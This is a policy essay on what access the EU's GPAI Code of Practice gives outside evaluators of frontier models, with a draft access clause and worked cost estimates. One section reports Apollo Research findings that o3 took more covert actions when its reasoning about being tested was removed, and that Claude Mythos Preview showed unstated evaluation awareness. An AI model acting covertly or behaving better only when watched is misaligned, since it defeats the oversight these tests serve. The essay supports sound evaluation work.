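The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) goes further than these proposals because developers can sign it. It sets out how companies with the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary and enforcement of the underlying rules starts on 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will assume that those following the Code comply with the Act.

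Under the Code, developers must give both their evaluation teams and independent external evaluators adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". A developer doesn't need external evaluators if its model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

Two definitions in the Code's glossary are in tension over whether logits are compulsory. "Including" introduces a minimum, which would make them compulsory. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing risk, which makes them compulsory only when an evaluation needs them. The developer is the first to decide whether an evaluation does.

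A developer could argue that logits are rarely necessary, because the Code allows qualitative risk estimates, such as a rating of "moderate", which can be reached without scoring. An evaluator could reply that the Code also requires high scientific rigour, and lists large enough samples and statistical power among the examples of how to show it. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million attempts, estimating that rate by counting would take 100 million answers for a 10% relative error, so scoring is necessary in any ordinary sense. The argument is much weaker for a behaviour that appears once in ten attempts.

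The standard could also fall over time. "Appropriate" methods may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the Code defines best practice partly by what developers accept. Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities as state of the art, citing as a precedent that OpenAI has provided them in the past. That precedent weakens if developers keep withdrawing the feature. The Code's definition of the state of the art is a more reliable basis for requiring access, because it refers to the forefront of research as well as of governance and technology.

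"Logits" is also vague, since it could mean the full distribution or five values for each token the model generated. The Code adds "or other forms of raw model outputs" in brackets, which allows more options but doesn't specify who chooses among them.

The Code gives external evaluators a weaker claim to access once a model is on the market. Developers must offer them free access to the most capable version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The list omits logits, even though checks for model changes take place after release. Developers must also describe the access they gave evaluators in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, but they don't have to list what evaluators requested and didn't get.

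### What outside evaluators receive

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reported what eight developers had told it or published about external testing. Five of the eight gave some detail.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest test period | Query limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release version through the API | Not given | Not given |
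| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | 2 to 3 weeks | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | API with safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Above public limits, but capped |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | Above public limits, but capped |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model | Not given | None |

No entry mentions log-probabilities, but some testers may have had them, since the entries describe access mainly by which safeguards the developer removed. The entries also group "helpful-only or base model" in one category, so readers can't tell who could test a base model. Whether an evaluator could measure prediction loss or repeat OpenAI's comparison of calibration before and after post-training depends on which of the two they had.

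Outside evaluators also had little time. The Code considers at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most risks. OpenAI's longest testing period was shorter, and Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest that log-probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because evaluators need fewer samples for the same precision. This is true for one-token answers and for rare answers that an evaluator can score, but it barely applies to models that reason at length.

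Outside evaluators got deeper access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside companies. In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

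Employee-like access could cover every row of the opening table, because people who train language models routinely work with base models and their log-probabilities. But the term describes a status without specifying permissions, and the access helps only the people who have it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, puts their number at six. It doesn't help a university group that wants to check their estimates from outside.

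The agreement is more useful as a model for publication terms. Boero reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the October assessment, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's published assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the public case is weak.

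### Log-probabilities or the model's internals

There is a good case for giving outside evaluators a separate right to log-probabilities. Evaluators don't need a copy of the weights to get them, scoring a text takes little computation, and a developer can limit what the log-probabilities reveal by returning one rounded total per text. The main objection is that log-probabilities may be the wrong thing to ask for.

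Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes that objection, although it doesn't discuss log-probabilities directly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception before release, warns about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use. It recommends, at minimum, access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and intermediate activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). The paper mentions logits only where it summarises the EU Code.

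Its clearest evidence comes from a project with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. Removing the model's reasoning about whether it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Perfect log-probabilities would have made the misleading figure more exact but would not have exposed this problem. About 660 runs are enough to measure a rate of 13.2% with a relative error of 10%, so sampling noise was not the main source of error. Evaluation awareness caused a much larger error, since the rate without that reasoning was 1.8 times as high.

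For very rare behaviour, correcting for evaluation awareness is not enough. It might double the rate of a harmful answer from one in a million to two in a million, but an evaluator who draws 10,000 answers would almost certainly see none either way. The evaluator needs to score answers by log-probability to estimate the rate, and still needs to deal with evaluation awareness to know whether the estimate applies outside the test.

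Prefill can help with part of Apollo Research's problem. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary API access doesn't allow. If an API let evaluators write the start of both the reasoning and the answer, they could run a similar experiment without access to activations. This would not detect awareness that the model leaves out of its reasoning. Apollo Research cites an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview in which Anthropic used the model's internal activations to look for such awareness. The analysis found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. The 6.5% figure depends on how well the method reads activations, but no analysis of text or log-probabilities could have replaced that method.

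Log-probabilities and activations solve different problems, so a developer shouldn't be allowed to substitute one for the other. The stronger argument for requesting only activations is that evaluators may get just one concession from a developer. In that case, evaluators testing for deception should choose activations, while those looking for rare harmful answers, leaked benchmarks or unannounced model changes should choose log-probabilities.

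Apollo Research also proposes a parity rule that would help both. If a developer's own evaluations relied on a kind of access, outside evaluators should receive something equivalent, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. The rule would already cover scoring at Anthropic, because researchers there used scoring to forecast rare behaviour in Claude models. Its weakness is that it would not require a developer to provide the access needed for a test the developer never runs internally.

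### A sample clause

The following clause would fit in an evaluation agreement or in guidance on what "appropriate" access means. It assumes that only a small number of vetted evaluators will have access.

For the model under assessment, the developer will provide:

1. Scoring. For any text that the evaluator submits as the model's answer to a prompt, the developer returns the log-probability at temperature 1, before any truncation or token bias. The developer may return a single total for each text, rounded to one decimal place.
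2. Prefill. The evaluator may write the start of an answer, and the start of the reasoning if the model reasons first, and have the model continue.
3. Untruncated sampling. The developer provides independent samples at temperature 1, with no top-k or top-p limit, stored replies, watermark or output filter. On request, it also provides samples with the settings customers get. Where the model can answer without reasoning, the evaluator may choose either mode.
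4. A fixed version. The developer keeps the weights and system prompt unchanged throughout the assessment, and keeps that version available to the evaluator for as long as customers can use a model of the same name. If the assessment concerns pretraining, these permissions also apply to the base model.
5. Query volume. The developer allows enough queries to complete the agreed tests at the precision stated in the test plan. It may count queries to enforce a limit, but may not store or analyse their content without the evaluator's permission.
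6. Refusals. The developer answers each request for access in writing within five business days and gives a reason for any refusal. The evaluator may publish the request, the refusal, the reason and the conclusions it affects.

The first item specifies text that the evaluator submits, so a developer can't satisfy it by providing log-probabilities only for text the model generates. A single rounded total is precise enough for importance sampling, but testing calibration where the model is nearly certain requires finer rounding, so the parties can agree on an exception for short answers.

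The fifth item follows the Code, which bars developers from storing or analysing external evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. Otherwise, evaluators who submitted a secret benchmark for scoring would be giving it to the developer. The restriction also rules out some security checks, such as searching the submitted text for signs of an attack, so developers have to rely more on vetting evaluators and setting numerical limits on use.

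The last item is based on METR's right to disclose redactions. A refusal should also affect the evaluator's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide, with a fair process for settling disputes. For rare behaviour, the evaluator can express this inference as a number. If none of 10,000 answers is harmful and the developer refuses scoring, the evaluator should report that the rate could be as high as 0.0003, and anyone deciding on a release should use that figure instead of zero.

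### Testing the clause on rare harmful answers

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate how often a model answers each of 313 harmful requests when reasoning is off, with a relative error of 20% at a rate of 0.0001. Sampling responses and counting those that answer the request would take about 250,000 responses per request, or 78 million in all.

Under the clause, an open-weight proposal model writes the first ten tokens of each answer, and the tested model, prefilled with those tokens, writes the rest. The evaluator then scores the openings that led to harmful answers. If 11% of the finished answers are harmful, and the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two models varies by 0.5 per token, as in the earlier example, then by the earlier error formula the evaluator needs about 2,700 answers and 300 scored openings per request. All 313 requests together take roughly 950,000 queries,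 or 48,000 per business day over the Code's 20 days.

Leaving out any one permission changes the result:

| What the developer changes | Effect on the test |
|---|---|
| Returns log-probabilities only for generated text | The evaluator can't calculate the weights and goes back to counting 78 million answers |
| Refuses prefill | The proposal model must write whole answers, and the weights become useless at 50 tokens or more |
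| Fixes top-p at 0.99 | The estimate leaves out harmful continuations that truncation removes |
| Updates the model halfway through | The estimate mixes two models and may describe neither |
| Allows 10,000 queries per business day | The evaluator finishes about 66 of the 313 requests |

The clause works much less well when hidden reasoning is switched on. The evaluator could have the proposal model write the first ten tokens of the reasoning instead of the answer, but this helps only if those tokens largely determine whether the model complies. Otherwise the evaluator has to sample full answers and count how many comply. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer, 78 million answers would use about 156 billion tokens and cost about $1.9 million at the $12 per million tokens assumed earlier. That is several times what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their lowest level. Testing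 only the five most worrying requests would cost about $30,000.

A test plan could therefore use scoring on all 313 requests without reasoning, then use counting on a handful of them with reasoning. The choice of that handful is a weak point, because the requests most likely to succeed without reasoning may not be the most dangerous ones with reasoning.

### Testing the clause on model changes

Suppose the developer has released the model, and the evaluator wants to know whether customers are getting the version that passed the safety test. The evaluator could cheaply score the same short texts every week through its own account, but this would show only that its own version has not changed, which is already promised in the fourth item.

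A better check is to buy 200 answers through an ordinary customer account and score them with the fixed version, looking for answers it rates as far less likely than its own usual answers. API-TAIL works the same way but needs a trusted local copy of the model. Under the clause, the fixed version serves as that trusted copy. The developer also can't easily send the evaluator to the old model, because nothing visibly links the customer account to the evaluator.

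Without the fourth item's time limit, the developer could withdraw the fixed version three months after release, and the evaluator would lose the only reliable reference while customers were still using the product. The third item matters too, because the evaluator needs samples made with customers' settings to learn how unlikely a normal answer can be.

Even so, the check fails on a model that always reasons before answering, because the fixed version can't meaningfully score an answer without the hidden reasoning that led to it. The evaluator would have to collect whole answers from both versions and compare them as text. The clause still helps because it gives the evaluator a fixed version to compare with the customers' answers.
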